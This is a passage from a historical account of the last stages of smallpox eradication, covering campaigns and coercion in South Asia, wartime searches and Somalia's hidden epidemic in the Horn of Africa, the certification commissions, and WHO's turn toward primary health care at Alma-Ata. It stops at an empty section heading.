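India began 1975 with a campaign called "Operation-Smallpox Zero". It sent 15–20 workers or more to each new outbreak, instead of three or four, and searchers visited every house within 16 km. A typical operation cost about US$2,700. India's last patient was Saiban Bibi, a homeless woman from Bangladesh who was begging at a railway station in Assam. She went to hospital on 26 May. Nine trains had stopped at the station over the previous few days, but nobody else is known to have caught the disease.

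In Bangladesh, smallpox was spreading fast again. Floods and famine had sent refugees into the cities, and the government then bulldozed slums, scattering another 50,000–100,000 people. The number of infected villages rose from 91 in October 1974 to 1,280 in April 1975. The president declared a national emergency, foreign donors paid for more staff, and soon about 12,000 people were working on smallpox every day. By July only 131 villages were infected.

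On 14 November WHO announced that Bangladesh had gone two months without a case. The next day a telegram reported one on Bhola Island. Searchers there had met an eight-year-old girl with fresh pockmarks, who told them about other patients in the next village. One was Rahima Banu, aged three, who had fallen ill on 16 October. Guards watched her house while teams vaccinated the 18,150 people living within about 2.4 km and searched every house on the island. They found no later cases. Rahima Banu was the last person in the world to catch variola major naturally.

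### Vaccination by force

Staff vaccinated some people against their will. *India and the Himalayan Area* reprints a report from May 1975 in which a supervisor in Bihar described climbing over the walls of a family's compound and vaccinating the family by force. The family had hidden a baby boy, who went unvaccinated and developed smallpox. A doctor then moved into the house, and staff searched it room by room every day.

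Other measures left people little choice. In 1972, staff at a refugee camp in Khulna gave relief supplies only to people who accepted vaccination. At Jamshedpur, staff barricaded the roads and let nobody through without vaccination. Military police sealed off an infected village at a Jain pilgrimage site in Bihar, where many people objected to vaccination. Staff also persuaded a religious leader to recommend it.

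In a 1995 article, the historian Paul Greenough examined intimidation and coercion in the campaign's last years. He quoted Stanley Music, an American epidemiologist in Bangladesh, who recalled that his teams broke down locked doors and chased people who ran away. Greenough warned that such coercion could turn people against later vaccination campaigns. Sanjoy Bhattacharya's history of the Indian campaign, *Expunging Variola* (2006), also describes the use of force, alongside much negotiation and disagreement among officials.

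Music's defence was that staff could not let people die needlessly. People who refused vaccination also put others at risk, and one hidden patient could restart an epidemic. This is a strong argument for vaccinating a patient's family and close neighbours, since the disease killed about one patient in six, but a much weaker one for vaccinating people who had been nowhere near a patient. Force could also fail, as it did with the baby in Bihar, while food and money often persuaded families to stay at home.

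Nobody knows how common force was. The programme's targets covered delays and missed contacts, not refusals, and much of the evidence comes from staff who chose to write about their own actions. The best-documented incidents happened around outbreaks in the last two years, when teams had a strong reason to override refusals because they had to vaccinate every person on their lists and answer to a senior epidemiologist for late cases.

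## Ethiopia and Somalia, 1971–1977: the last cases, in wartime

Of the countries that had endemic smallpox in 1967, Ethiopia was the last to join the Intensified Programme. Its campaign began in January 1971, after the government had refused for nearly three years even to receive WHO's smallpox staff. According to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, another chapter of the WHO history, most of the opposition came from the country's malaria programme. It had 8,000 workers and spent more than US$8 million a year, mainly foreign aid, but was making little progress. Its American adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart persuaded the health minister that a smallpox campaign would wreck theirs. Officials also assumed that eradicating smallpox would cost as much as eradicating malaria, but WHO spent about US$13.5 million on smallpox in Ethiopia over eleven years, less than the malaria programme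 spent in two.

In October 1969, while the minister was abroad, a subordinate approved a visit by Donald Henderson and his colleague Ehsan Shafa, who flew in at once. The minister was not pleased to find them there, but he gave them two weeks to write a plan, then showed little interest in it. Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian doctor who ran the hospital of the Imperial Guard, took the plan to Emperor Haile Selassie, who ordered the minister to support it. The malaria programme still would not help. When the smallpox staff asked to borrow some of its spare vehicles, they were told that all were in use, and later learned that the vehicles had been moved to a remote desert depot.

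Once teams started looking, they found only variola minor, which killed 1.5% of recorded patients. Because the disease was mild, the government gave the campaign little support until 1975, and villagers saw less reason to accept vaccination.

### Searching on foot

For the first six months the field staff was 39 people with six Land Rovers, in a country of about 25 million. More than half the population lived over a day's walk from any road. In 1970 the government still disputed that Ethiopia had smallpox, according to a summary on the Land Portal, although the country reported 722 cases that year. By the end of June 1971 the staff had recorded 13,447 cases, more than India had in the whole of 1970. Early on, Henderson found their counts so hard to believe that he cabled a warning against counting rumours. The staff replied indignantly that they had confirmed every case.

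Ethiopia relied on surveillance-containment from the start, though it also planned mass vaccination in the few towns. Pairs of workers walked or rode mules for three or four weeks at a time, and each pair was responsible for 500,000 to 2 million people. They asked about smallpox at markets, schools and churches, which drew people from many kilometres around.

In June 1972 a surveillance officer, James Siemon, tested this method with one vaccinator in a mountainous district of 275,000 people. None of the officials, village leaders or health workers they met knew of any cases. But five people at markets and schools described the same small outbreak, which was two to nine hours' walk away. It had eight cases, and later surveys found no other outbreak in the district. Two people could therefore search a very large area in two weeks, as long as they could walk through it safely and the residents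 would talk to them.

| Year | Reported cases | Staff at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 26,329 | 67 |
| 1972 | 16,999 | 82 |
| 1973 | 5,414 | 82 |
| 1974 | 4,439 | 241 |
| 1975 | 3,935 | 1,278 |
| 1976 | 915 | 1,072 |

Reported cases in Ethiopia fell by about four fifths between 1971 and 1973, though the campaign never had more than about 80 people in those years. Rising immunity helped, since the epidemic had left many people immune and the campaign had given 8.3 million vaccinations, enough for a third of the population. Then the decline slowed. Most of the remaining smallpox was in the central highlands, where many people refused vaccination and fighting often kept the teams out.

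Many of those who refused were Amhara, who preferred variolation, the older practice of infecting people through the skin with matter from a patient's sores. The staff attributed 12% of the cases in 1971 to variolation. Some villagers accepted vaccine only on the wrist, where variolators applied the matter, and others only from a jet injector. But in the south, villagers invented outbreaks so that a vaccination team would come.

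### Revolution, helicopters and kidnappings

Starting in late 1973, drought and famine killed an estimated 200,000 people in Ethiopia, and refugees carried smallpox into provinces that had been free of it. In 1974 a revolution overthrew the emperor. The revolt in the northern province of Eritrea intensified, violence spread in the highlands, and ethnic Somali guerrillas fought the government in the Ogaden, a desert region on the Somali border. Austria and the United States withdrew their remaining volunteers in 1975, but Japan's stayed.

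The revolution also helped the campaign in some ways. The new government gave it top priority and sent 60,000 students to teach villagers to read, some of whom joined the search. New farmers' associations gave the teams local leaders to work with. After smallpox ended in Asia in 1975, WHO could also send more money and experienced epidemiologists.

From November 1974, two leased helicopters carried teams into the highlands and collected them 7–10 days later. The helicopters cost about US$250 an hour to fly and needed fuel depots that trucks could reach. People in many areas resisted vaccination less than before, which the staff attributed partly to the spectacle of a team arriving by air. A hand grenade destroyed one helicopter shortly after it landed in a village, and a bullet through the fuel line forced another down on fire. In April 1977 guerrillas captured a Canadian pilot, William Waugh,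 and threatened to kill him unless they received 40,000 Ethiopian dollars. They released him after four days without receiving the money.

In June 1977, when Ethiopia had no known smallpox but teams were still checking rumours, guerrillas stopped a car carrying Claudio do Amaral, a Brazilian epidemiologist, and four colleagues. Four local staff volunteered to be dropped in the area to search for the captives. One of the guerrilla leaders told do Amaral that he already knew the names and postings of all the campaign's epidemiologists. His men handed the captives over to the Somali authorities eight days after seizing them.

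The guerrillas protected the teams more often than they attacked them. In one town they warned a team to leave because they were about to attack, and fighting broke out as the team's helicopter took off. They may have tolerated the campaign because the teams came only to find patients and vaccinate people. The government's opponents also often knew locally recruited workers personally and let them through. The work was still dangerous. In Gojam, a highland province, dissidents killed one worker and captured another, whom they presumably also killed.

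### Where teams could not go

Eritrea had a civil war throughout the campaign, yet it was one of the first provinces to eliminate smallpox. The campaign had only one worker there at first, Tadesse Fissehaye, an Eritrean who explained his work to the rebels and won their cooperation. He could usually travel wherever there was an outbreak. He contained 65 outbreaks in 1971 and 10 in 1972, and the last case not imported from another province occurred in December 1972.

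The Blue Nile gorge was much harder. It took at least two days to cross, and many of its inhabitants were hostile to strangers. For much of 1974 and 1975 no team could enter, so staff offered vaccination around the rim, where many people refused it. When staff heard rumours of smallpox in one village, a schoolboy with relatives there offered to investigate. He played with the village children and brought back scabs from a child who had had a rash. A laboratory confirmed smallpox, but the disease still kept spreading into the surrounding area from four infected districts in and beside the gorge.

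In January 1976 teams entered another part of the gorge that had been closed for nearly a year. The surrounding region, Gonder, had reported no cases for almost six months, but smallpox had been spreading in the gorge all along. A travelling musician had carried it 120 km north, where it caused 24 outbreaks. Armed civil guards now accompanied the teams, and the highlands had their last case in July. The campaign was also lucky. Fighting kept search teams from travelling widely through the gorge until 1977, but by then smallpox had died out there even though few people had been vaccinated.

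The campaign could therefore work during a war as long as its teams could reach the affected areas. In the Ogaden, the staff had also wrongly expected smallpox to die out by itself among scattered nomads, and had sent their best people elsewhere. When Henderson visited in February 1976, he found an unguarded isolation hut in the middle of a nomad camp, with a stream of visitors. A reorganised team with more than 200 local workers then began systematic searches. Fighting kept them out of the southern part of the neighbouring Bale region until mid-July. On 22 July they discovered an outbreak in the village of Dimo that had begun in early June. The last of its 16 patients, a three-year-old girl named Amina Salat, fell ill on 9 August 1976.

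### How Somalia hid its epidemic

Seven weeks passed without a known case anywhere in the world, and WHO prepared to announce this in October. On 27 September, CDC's laboratory in Atlanta found poxvirus in samples from two patients in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia.

Henderson's office had doubted Somalia's reports for some time. According to *Somalia and Djibouti*, the government reported 38 imported cases between October 1972 and February 1976 and said that only one had led to further cases, four in a single household. No other country had contained importations nearly so well, and Somalia had few smallpox staff and no organised search. Health workers had supposedly discovered 20 of the 30 dated cases within three days of the rash, faster than India's huge search force and at a stage when even experienced doctors had trouble recognising smallpox. WHO had also heard of some cases from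 embassies in Mogadishu before the government admitted them.

In February 1976 Henderson warned WHO's regional adviser that smallpox could become epidemic in Somalia. But neither the government nor the embassies reported any cases over the next six months, and WHO's senior staff were busy elsewhere and did not visit. *Somalia and Djibouti* acknowledges that they should have done more to check. Its account deserves some trust on this point because it comes from the people who ran the campaign.

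The Somali authorities said that the first five patients had caught smallpox in Ethiopia. WHO initially accepted this. In remarks from that autumn, which the Lasker Foundation published, it described five imported cases and called the containment "rapid and thorough". Ethiopian and WHO staff, with helicopters and 150 local searchers, spent six months searching the areas the patients had named and found no smallpox.

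Smallpox was already endemic in Somalia, as the Somali staff and WHO's smallpox adviser there knew. Smallpox patients in Mogadishu went to two parts of the same hospital, but officials reported the cases in only one. The official number of hospital patients for 1976 was 34, while an unofficial register, which WHO's staff did not see until 1978, listed more than 500. Outside the capital, the WHO adviser and a regional medical officer confirmed an outbreak of 17 cases late in 1976, but nobody reported it officially.

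Somali officials had several motives for not admitting the outbreaks. Somali staff had long criticised Ethiopia's campaign, sometimes with reason, and did not believe that Ethiopia had ended smallpox first. Their government supported the guerrillas in the Ogaden and hoped to unite all Somalis in one state, so being named as the last infected country was especially embarrassing. In November 1976 WHO's representative wrote that officials saw this as "some kind of international conspiracy". The health staff also thought that the problem was small and that they could solve it quietly. But they had little experience of containing smallpox, and they could not ask for help without admitting the outbreaks.

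Anyone who saw the patients could have recognised the disease, but the government restricted access to them. It did not let WHO's epidemiologists visit patients' homes, question people in the hospital or search outside the capital. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* records that the governments of Iran and Iraq also suppressed reports of smallpox in the early 1970s.

### What ended the concealment

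The Somali government gave way in two stages, first allowing samples to go to WHO in mid-September 1976. The chapter on Somalia suggests three reasons for this. Smallpox had reached the capital. Henderson had written that WHO might soon announce the world's last case, after which a discovery in Somalia would have been far more embarrassing. And Somali border police had arrested Bert van Ramshorst, a Dutch epidemiologist working in Ethiopia, and brought him to Mogadishu, where he met the health minister and convinced him that Ethiopia was searching seriously for cases.

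The second stage took another six months. WHO offered US$350,000 for a search of the south, but the minister demanded at least US$2 million. WHO's staff thought this exorbitant, although WHO spent US$2.2 million in Somalia in 1977. In December, Ivan Ladnyi, WHO's Soviet Assistant Director-General, got permission for its staff to visit the hospital and investigate cases throughout Mogadishu. Smallpox in the city soon declined. At a private meeting in January 1977, a Somali member of WHO's Executive Board agreed to a national search.

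On 15 March, health officials from Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and Sudan met in Nairobi to coordinate what they hoped would be final checks. A. I. Idris of Sudan was not convinced that smallpox had ended. In December a young man returning from Mogadishu had started a small outbreak in Kenya, and nobody had linked him to the known cases in Mogadishu. Idris concluded that there must be other, undetected cases. Days later, Somalia reported two cases near the Ethiopian border, and searchers soon found many more.

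Villagers continued to hide patients. In one village, Abdul Gadir El Sid, a Sudanese sanitarian working for WHO, saw people with fresh pockmarks, but everyone denied there had been any smallpox. He deliberately drove his car into deep mud. A crowd came out to help, and four of them had smallpox.

### The emergency of 1977

Searchers in Somalia found 157 cases in April, 636 in May and 1,388 in June. On 18 May the government declared a disaster, which allowed the United Nations to appeal for help, and Britain, Canada and Sweden flew in vehicles and supplies. The field staff grew from 381 in April to 3,301 in June. By the end of the year Somalia had reported 3,229 cases in 947 outbreaks, but only 13 deaths. Khan, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, transcribed WHO's handwritten list and counted 3,255 cases. The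 list also covers 1976, which may account for the difference.

The programme paid 200 Somali shillings, about US$32, to anyone who reported an unknown outbreak. Khan and colleagues report that the health worker who verified it received the same amount. Swedish epidemiologist Stefan Hanson, who worked in Gedo, a region on the Ethiopian and Kenyan borders, recalled that herders used the money to buy a young camel. In many areas, the programme learned of two thirds of the outbreaks through such reports. By late August, 77% of settled people and 70% of nomads knew about the reward.

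About half of Somalis were nomads. They moved in groups that averaged no more than 30–40 people, and fewer than a quarter of the groups stayed in one place for over a week. Searchers looked for fresh animal dung and morning campfire smoke. On some searches, vehicles dropped pairs of workers beside a road, and the workers walked 50–150 km across the desert to a landmark, questioning everyone they met. Supervisors could not easily check whether they had done so. Later, teams followed crossing routes, so several passed through the same villages on different days and could check one another's work.

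There was no map of Gedo, so camel herders helped Hanson draw one, as he recounts in *The last smallpox outbreaks in the world* (2024). They had names for every large tree, rock and hill, and knew how long it took to walk from one to another. Hanson's Somali counterpart had hired mostly young women who could read and write. Hanson replaced them with herders who were illiterate but knew the bush and its people. His driver later explained a mistake he had made in hiring. The hospital doctor who helped him choose workers had picked mainly members of the doctor's own clan, not the regional commissioner's, and Hanson soon had to leave the government guest house.

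Patients also had to be isolated, but nomads disliked the traditional isolation camps, some of which were 100 km from home. The camps were so badly run at first that patients walked out and spread smallpox. In most areas, the programme switched to isolating patients near their own group's camp, in a shelter surrounded by a thorn fence like those that protected livestock at night. It paid patients five shillings a day to stay inside and paid members of the group to guard and feed them. When the group moved, a health worker went with it.

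In Somalia, smallpox persisted among groups that had been thought too small to sustain it. In one group of about 45 nomads, it spread from person to person for more than five months and caused 19 cases. Few nomads in the south were immune when the epidemic began, so search teams mostly vaccinated everyone they met, although people in some places fled from them. By September, surveys in the south found vaccination scars on at least 90% of people. New outbreaks had already begun to decline in July, when better containment and wider vaccination were both under way, and it is unclear from the figures which contributed more.

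### Cooperation during the Ogaden war

In July 1977 the Somali army occupied most of the Ogaden, and Ethiopian health workers had to stop searching there. Until then the two countries' smallpox programmes had continued to exchange information, and between April and June Ethiopian staff checked 32 rumours that Somali staff had passed to them. The war also affected work inside Somalia, where the army banned the programme's radios and Hanson lost many of his searchers when the government mobilised young men.

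For almost two months nobody looked for smallpox in the occupied area because the Somali military barred both WHO epidemiologists and Somali health workers. In late August, WHO and Somali staff set up five posts along the border and hired people who had worked for the Ethiopian eradication campaign. These searchers crossed on foot and brought back samples from anyone with a fever and a rash. Some reported a steady flow of suspicious cases because they thought they had to justify their wages, so the laboratory results were an important check. By February 1978 the searchers had investigated 410 rumours and collected 151 samples, none of which contained smallpox virus.

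On 26 September 1977, while Ethiopia and Somalia were at war, the heads of their smallpox programmes attended a second meeting in Nairobi with delegates from Djibouti, Kenya and Sudan. All five countries promised to keep searching for cases. Somalia then had 29 infected villages.

People could misread even the rash at this stage. In Gedo that month, Hanson found smallpox in settlements that his predecessor had visited and judged to have only chickenpox. Smallpox had been spreading there since at least early August.

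### Ali Maow Maalin

On the night of 12 October, a driver carrying two smallpox patients from a nomad camp stopped at the hospital in Merca, a port of 30,000 people, to ask for directions. Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook, got in to show him the way to the smallpox office, about 100 metres away. Jason Weisfeld, an American epidemiologist who later traced Maalin's contacts, said in *Smallpox Eradication: Memories and Milestones*, a 2007 interview for CDC's staff, that Maalin was with the patients for five minutes at most.

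Maalin had once worked as a vaccinator for the smallpox programme. Weisfeld said that Maalin had been vaccinated, but nobody had checked whether the vaccine took. Evidently nobody followed him up as a contact either. He developed a fever on 22 October and entered the hospital, where doctors suspected malaria. When a rash appeared on the 26th, they decided it was chickenpox, partly because they believed he was immune to smallpox. He had many visitors in hospital and at home. By the 29th he suspected he had smallpox but told nobody, because he feared the isolation camp. A male nurse reported him the next day.

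Staff closed the hospital to new patients, posted police and vaccinated 54,777 people in two weeks. *Somalia and Djibouti* counts 91 people who had met Maalin face to face, 12 of them without a vaccination scar, and another 70 who had been in the hospital at the same time. Weisfeld gives the same total, 161, but CDC's *Smallpox Surveillance* (1978), which reprints a WHO report from December 1977, gives 211. No source explains the difference. The higher number may include some of the contacts' close relatives, whom Weisfeld also followed.

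Five of the contacts developed a fever, but none developed a rash. On 29 December, staff removed Merca from the list of active outbreaks. It was the last place on the list, and they began a two-year search for any outbreak they had missed.

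## Proving that smallpox was gone, 1971–1980

Governments could not get the main benefit of eradication until they stopped vaccinating, and to do that safely each had to trust the reports of all the others. They had good reason to distrust them, because every country's reporting of infectious disease was incomplete and some governments had hidden outbreaks, as Somalia did in 1976. WHO's smallpox staff could not resolve this distrust by vouching for the result, because they had an obvious stake in it.

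*The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the WHO history, traces their solution to earlier campaigns against malaria and the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*. In those campaigns, outside experts checked records that each country had compiled, since no visiting team could search a whole country by itself. The smallpox unit kept this arrangement but wanted inspectors who were independent of both WHO and the country under review.

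### The two-year rule

In 1962 WHO's Director-General suggested that a country could consider smallpox eradicated after a satisfactory vaccination programme and three years without a case. From 1967 the test was at least two years without a case, under surveillance good enough to have found one. Experts chose two years without much discussion, but later experience supported their choice. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, staff discovered outbreaks 10–34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, well within the two years.

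Malawi reported its last case in December 1969, but in April 1972 Ziaul Islam, a WHO epidemiologist, found 48 people with pockmarks in a remote southern area who had caught smallpox between April 1970 and February 1971. According to *Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*, the outbreak had died out without health staff noticing it. Declaring Malawi free of smallpox two years after its last reported case would still have been correct, because the last of these infections had occurred ten months earlier, but only because the virus had disappeared by itself. The quality of the search therefore mattered as much as the length of the wait, and WHO assessed that quality before inviting inspectors.

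### How the commissions worked

The first international commission visited South America in August 1973, two years after Brazil's last case. Alfredo Bica, Brazil's Secretary of Public Health, chaired it at his government's insistence, and other members had also worked on the South American campaign. WHO gave the commission no detailed plan, and it examined the records superficially. It recommended that the continent continue routine vaccination, although certification was meant to let countries stop. The commission correctly concluded that smallpox had gone, but its work would have given a sceptic little reason to believe it.

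WHO did better in Indonesia in 1974. Paul Wehrle, an American consultant, went there in advance to look for weaknesses in the surveillance, and later chaired the commission. Tens of thousands of village chiefs signed statements that they had searched for smallpox and found none. WHO asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate commission members, because any smallpox left in Indonesia would threaten its neighbours first. Both nominees arrived doubtful. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other suspected there were cases in the slums of Jakarta. Julie Sulianti Saroso, the Indonesian official responsible for disease control, invited the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". She was also a member of the commission, which WHO seldom allowed again.

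Later commissions followed much the same routine. The national health service, usually with WHO's help, wrote a report on its searches, suspected cases and laboratory results. Commission members studied it for two or three days, then split into small teams and travelled for one to three weeks. They chose where to go, and concentrated on areas with poor records or a high risk of smallpox. They could examine only a tiny share of the population, so their main task was to judge whether local staff would have found any smallpox that had occurred in the previous two years. If they were not satisfied, they had to specify what further work would satisfy them.

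In western Africa, most active searching had stopped long before a commission arrived in 1976. Its members relied partly on the six years that had passed since the last case. Health services had noticed outbreaks of other unusual diseases, such as Lassa fever, within a year, so they would probably have noticed smallpox too.

### What Yemen's scars showed

Yemen had no well-documented last outbreak from which to start counting. Fenner and colleagues conclude that variola major had apparently died out there before the WHO-supported programme began in 1969. In 1978 and 1979, teams looked for pockmarked faces in 920 localities, which held about a fifth of the country's population. They found 1,920 people with smallpox scars. None was under 10 years old, and the most recent infection dated from 1967.

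The children's unscarred faces were informative because smallpox would probably have marked them. About 70% of people who survived Asian variola major had permanent facial scars, although the youngest children scarred less often. Only 22.9% of Yemeni children under five had a vaccination scar, so most of them could have caught the disease. The scarred adults also showed that the searchers could recognise pockmarks.

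A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the survey could have missed. Suppose that 20 children scattered across Yemen had survived smallpox in the previous ten years. If the teams reached a fifth of them and 70% of those had scars, each child had a 14% chance of being a scarred child whom the teams saw. The chance of missing all 20 would be

0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%.

Each round of cases took about two weeks, so two years of continuous transmission would have required about 50 rounds and at least 50 patients. The teams would probably have seen signs of that. But patients lived close together, so a small outbreak could have fallen entirely within villages that nobody searched. The survey was therefore much better evidence against continuing transmission than against a single short outbreak.

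### When smallpox left no scars

Scar surveys were of little use where the last form of smallpox had been variola minor, which left few lasting scars. In Somalia, only 7% of patients had five or more facial pockmarks a year after recovery. Health workers in such countries looked for chickenpox instead, because people often confused the two diseases and a system that found most chickenpox would probably find smallpox too. They sent samples to the reference laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow, which tested 288 samples from around the world in 1974 and more than 4,200 a year in 1978 and 1979. No sample collected after October 1977 contained variola virus.

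*The Completion of Global Certification* describes the largest of these searches. Between November 1978 and April 1979, Ethiopian workers visited 20,322 of the country's 20,828 farmers' associations. Teams also returned to the sites of the last outbreaks in 64 districts. They found two outbreaks that staff had missed, but both had occurred before Ethiopia's last known case.

Errors in records could also cause false alarms. Madagascar reported 187 deaths from chickenpox in 1974, which suggested unrecognised variola major. The Global Commission, which would make the final decision, postponed its approval, and Islam went to check the original records. He found that clerks had attributed measles deaths to chickenpox, made typing errors and used the wrong forms, and he corrected the figure to 8.

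In 1978, WHO also offered US$1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case that had spread from person to person. Reports arrived from many countries, including France and the United States, but nobody earned the reward.

### China and other closed countries

In October 1977 WHO asked 17 outside experts what evidence it should require from the rest of the world. Most of them then joined the Global Commission, which WHO set up early in 1978. They asked for full inspections in countries where smallpox had recently been endemic, and for expert visits or detailed reports where the risk was lower or access was difficult. Every other country only had to sign a statement that it had been free of smallpox for two years.

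China was the largest gap in the evidence. WHO officials had no access to the country before 1972, and even after that they struggled to learn how and when smallpox had ended there. A WHO team visited in July 1979, and the Global Commission had its report by November. China did not tell WHO until 1984 that people practising variolation had caused outbreaks in the mid-1960s. The Commission had therefore relied on an incomplete history when it accepted that China was free of smallpox, though its conclusion was correct.

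Iran and Iraq had concealed smallpox epidemics in the early 1970s. Iran had reported 31 cases to WHO, but in 1978 it confidentially told a small group of Commission members that there had been 1,996. The Iranian revolution prevented the planned inspection, so the Commission relied on documents and on earlier visits by WHO staff. Iraq had reported 37 cases but probably had at least 800, and its government was still reluctant to discuss them. The commission that visited Iraq concentrated on whether smallpox had been present in the previous two years. This was a sensible compromise, because other countries needed to know whether Iraq still had smallpox, and pressing for a confession might have led Iraq to deny the inspectors access.

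Southern Rhodesia was in the middle of a civil war and had no seat at the World Health Assembly. WHO sent two consultants acceptable to the Rhodesian government. They flew to rough airstrips in small planes, then travelled with soldiers in an armoured lorry. The authorities gathered thousands of children for them to examine each day. Relying on the authorities made the check less independent than choosing villages without notice, but the consultants also visited health services and reviewed laboratory tests, and they found no sign of recent smallpox.

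The evidence from Cambodia, then called Democratic Kampuchea, was thinner. WHO staff wrote the country's report from files in Manila and needed the government to endorse it. In January 1979 a new government took power in Phnom Penh, but the United Nations still recognised its rivals. WHO approached both sides. In November the health minister in Phnom Penh endorsed the report, and the Commission accepted the endorsement. It added little to what was known about the disease, and the better evidence was that Cambodia had reported no cases since 1959 and that neighbouring countries had been free of smallpox for years.

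### Could animals have kept the virus?

The Global Commission also had to decide whether smallpox could return. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, the clearest research question at the start of the Intensified Programme was whether variola virus had a natural reservoir.

An animal host would have defeated the campaign even if health workers had stopped every human outbreak. Vaccinating people would not have removed the virus from animals, and somebody would eventually have caught it from one. Each year without vaccination would have left more people able to pass it on, so countries would have had to keep vaccinating, which is control rather than eradication. The Rockefeller Foundation's health commission had chosen yellow fever for worldwide eradication in 1915, but that goal became untenable in the mid-1930s, when researchers realised that the yellow fever virus also lived in animals.

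Monkeys were the first animals suspected of being a reservoir of smallpox, because they can catch it in the laboratory. WHO staff asked institutions that kept monkeys about outbreaks of pox diseases, and virologists tested wild monkeys, rodents and other animals, especially in western and central Africa. Some of the animals had antibodies to an orthopoxvirus, but this did not prove that they had been infected with variola, because related viruses produce similar antibodies.

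One of those relatives was monkeypox virus, which Danish scientists had discovered in captive monkeys in 1958. In 1970 doctors in Zaire found it in a nine-month-old boy whose illness looked like smallpox. Health workers identified about 50 patients in western and central Africa during the 1970s, most of them in Zaire. Most had probably caught the virus from animals. It could spread between people, but fewer than one in ten unvaccinated household contacts fell ill, compared with more than half for variola major. Chains of infection soon ended, so it seemed that monkeypox could cause scattered cases but would not replace smallpox. However, many people around these patients still had immunity from smallpox vaccine, and nobody could yet observe how monkeypox would spread in a population without that immunity.

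The "whitepox" viruses were more alarming. A Dutch laboratory found two of them in kidney cells from apparently healthy monkeys in 1964, and during the 1970s scientists in Moscow reported four more from wild animals caught in Zaire, including a chimpanzee. The viruses were named for the white spots they produced on the membranes of chick embryos. Variola also produces white spots, and the viruses were practically indistinguishable from it in laboratory tests. If they came from the animals, smallpox had an animal reservoir after all. The Moscow scientists also reported that monkeypox virus could give rise to whitepox, which would have meant that a new smallpox virus could emerge from a living relative.

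Both laboratories worked with variola virus, so contamination was an obvious alternative explanation. In the early 1980s, virologists matched the Dutch viruses to variola from India that the same laboratory had been handling at the time. DNA studies showed that monkeypox and variola differ in too many places for a simple mutation to turn one into the other. The evidence of contamination was more direct for the Dutch viruses than for those from Zaire, but nobody has since found variola in wild animals.

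The Commission had to decide before this work was finished. Its best evidence was the absence of smallpox in people. By December 1979, western Africa had gone more than nine years without a case and Zaire more than eight, although millions of people in both places lived near wild monkeys and rodents. Health workers there were finding monkeypox, a much rarer disease, so they would probably have found smallpox if animals had been passing it to people.

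### The final decision

In all, 22 international commissions visited 63 countries between 1973 and 1979. The Global Commission assessed another 16 by other means, bringing the number of countries specially checked to 79. It held its last meeting in Geneva in December 1979. On 9 December it certified the last two countries, China and Cambodia, as free of smallpox, and its members signed a declaration that the disease was gone. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, representing all 155 member states, unanimously accepted the Commission's findings.

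The Global Commission, which had 22 members from 20 countries, was not wholly independent of the campaign. Donald Henderson was a member, and Isao Arita, his successor as head of WHO's smallpox unit, was the commission's secretary. This was less serious than Bica's role in South America had been, because the wider system of inspections involved many more people. The country commissions drew on 76 experts from 48 countries, so one group of insiders could not easily have controlled the result.

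The Commission certified that the disease had ended, but did not certify that all stocks of the virus had been destroyed. Inspectors could check whether people were still catching smallpox, but *The Certification of Eradication* calls it impracticable and unenforceable to ensure that no laboratory still held the virus.

*Lessons and Benefits*, written by the programme's historians in 1988, warned that certification, like the campaign itself, could not serve as a template for other problems of trust between nations. They had designed it for one disease, whose continued spread would produce visible patients. They thought some of its principles could still help with AIDS, cholera, chemical or nuclear contamination, and similar problems. An international organisation should oversee the assessment, and respected scientists from different countries should carry it out critically and publish their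 findings. The smallpox inspectors had not always met the standard of publication themselves, since they accepted Iran's account of its epidemic in confidence.

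## Single-disease campaigns and primary health care after Alma-Ata

While inspectors were still certifying countries as free of smallpox, WHO's leaders were turning away from the kind of campaign that had ended it. The Intensified Programme was a vertical programme, meaning it dealt with one disease and had its own staff, budget and targets. In September 1978, eleven months after Maalin fell ill, WHO and UNICEF brought delegates from 134 governments to Alma-Ata, the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan. The delegates approved by acclamation a declaration that put primary health care at the centre of health policy.

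Primary health care meant basic services for a whole community, close to home and planned with the people who used them. Public health officials call such services horizontal, because the same staff deal with many problems. The Alma-Ata declaration's minimum list included health education, food, safe water, sanitation, care for mothers and children, family planning, immunisation, essential drugs and treatment of common illnesses. Its goal was for everyone to be healthy enough by 2000 to lead "a socially and economically productive life".

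### Why WHO changed direction

The failure of malaria eradication did much to discredit vertical programmes. WHO essentially gave up the goal after a review in 1969. But ordinary health services had a poor record too. *Kenneth Newell* (Litsios, 2021) describes a study that WHO's Executive Board received in January 1973. The study concluded that WHO's efforts since the early 1950s to build up basic health services had failed and that a "major crisis" was close. Hospitals absorbed the money, and medical training set doctors apart from the people they served.

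Litsios suspects that the dramatic language came from his former boss Kenneth Newell, the New Zealand doctor who ran WHO's division for strengthening health services. Newell's division collected examples of alternatives, the most famous of which were China's "barefoot doctors", health workers who lived in the villages they served, focused on prevention and combined Western with traditional medicine.

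Halfdan Mahler, a Danish tuberculosis specialist, succeeded Candau as Director-General in 1973. He had worked in India for most of the 1950s, and former colleagues quoted in *Negotiating social medicine in a postcolonial context* trace his support for primary health care to what he saw there. In 1974 he told WHO advisers that the organisation had "no right to impose on Governments", according to *Visualising Primary Health Care*. The smallpox staff were more willing to press governments, and sometimes went straight to heads of state when health officials stalled. In 1980, the year smallpox was declared eradicated, Mahler called the idea of choosing more diseases for worldwide eradication "tempting but illusory".

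The change had begun before he took office. The number of WHO projects on basic health services rose from 85 in 1965 to 156 in 1971 (Cueto, 2004). Cold War rivalry then helped produce the conference, as it had the smallpox campaign, but this time the Soviet Union's rival was China. Dmitri Venediktov, the Soviet delegate, told the conference's organiser that WHO's adoption of primary health care was a Chinese victory, which Moscow could not permit. The Soviet government offered US$2 million on condition that the conference be held in the Soviet Union. China did not attend.

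### The case against campaigns

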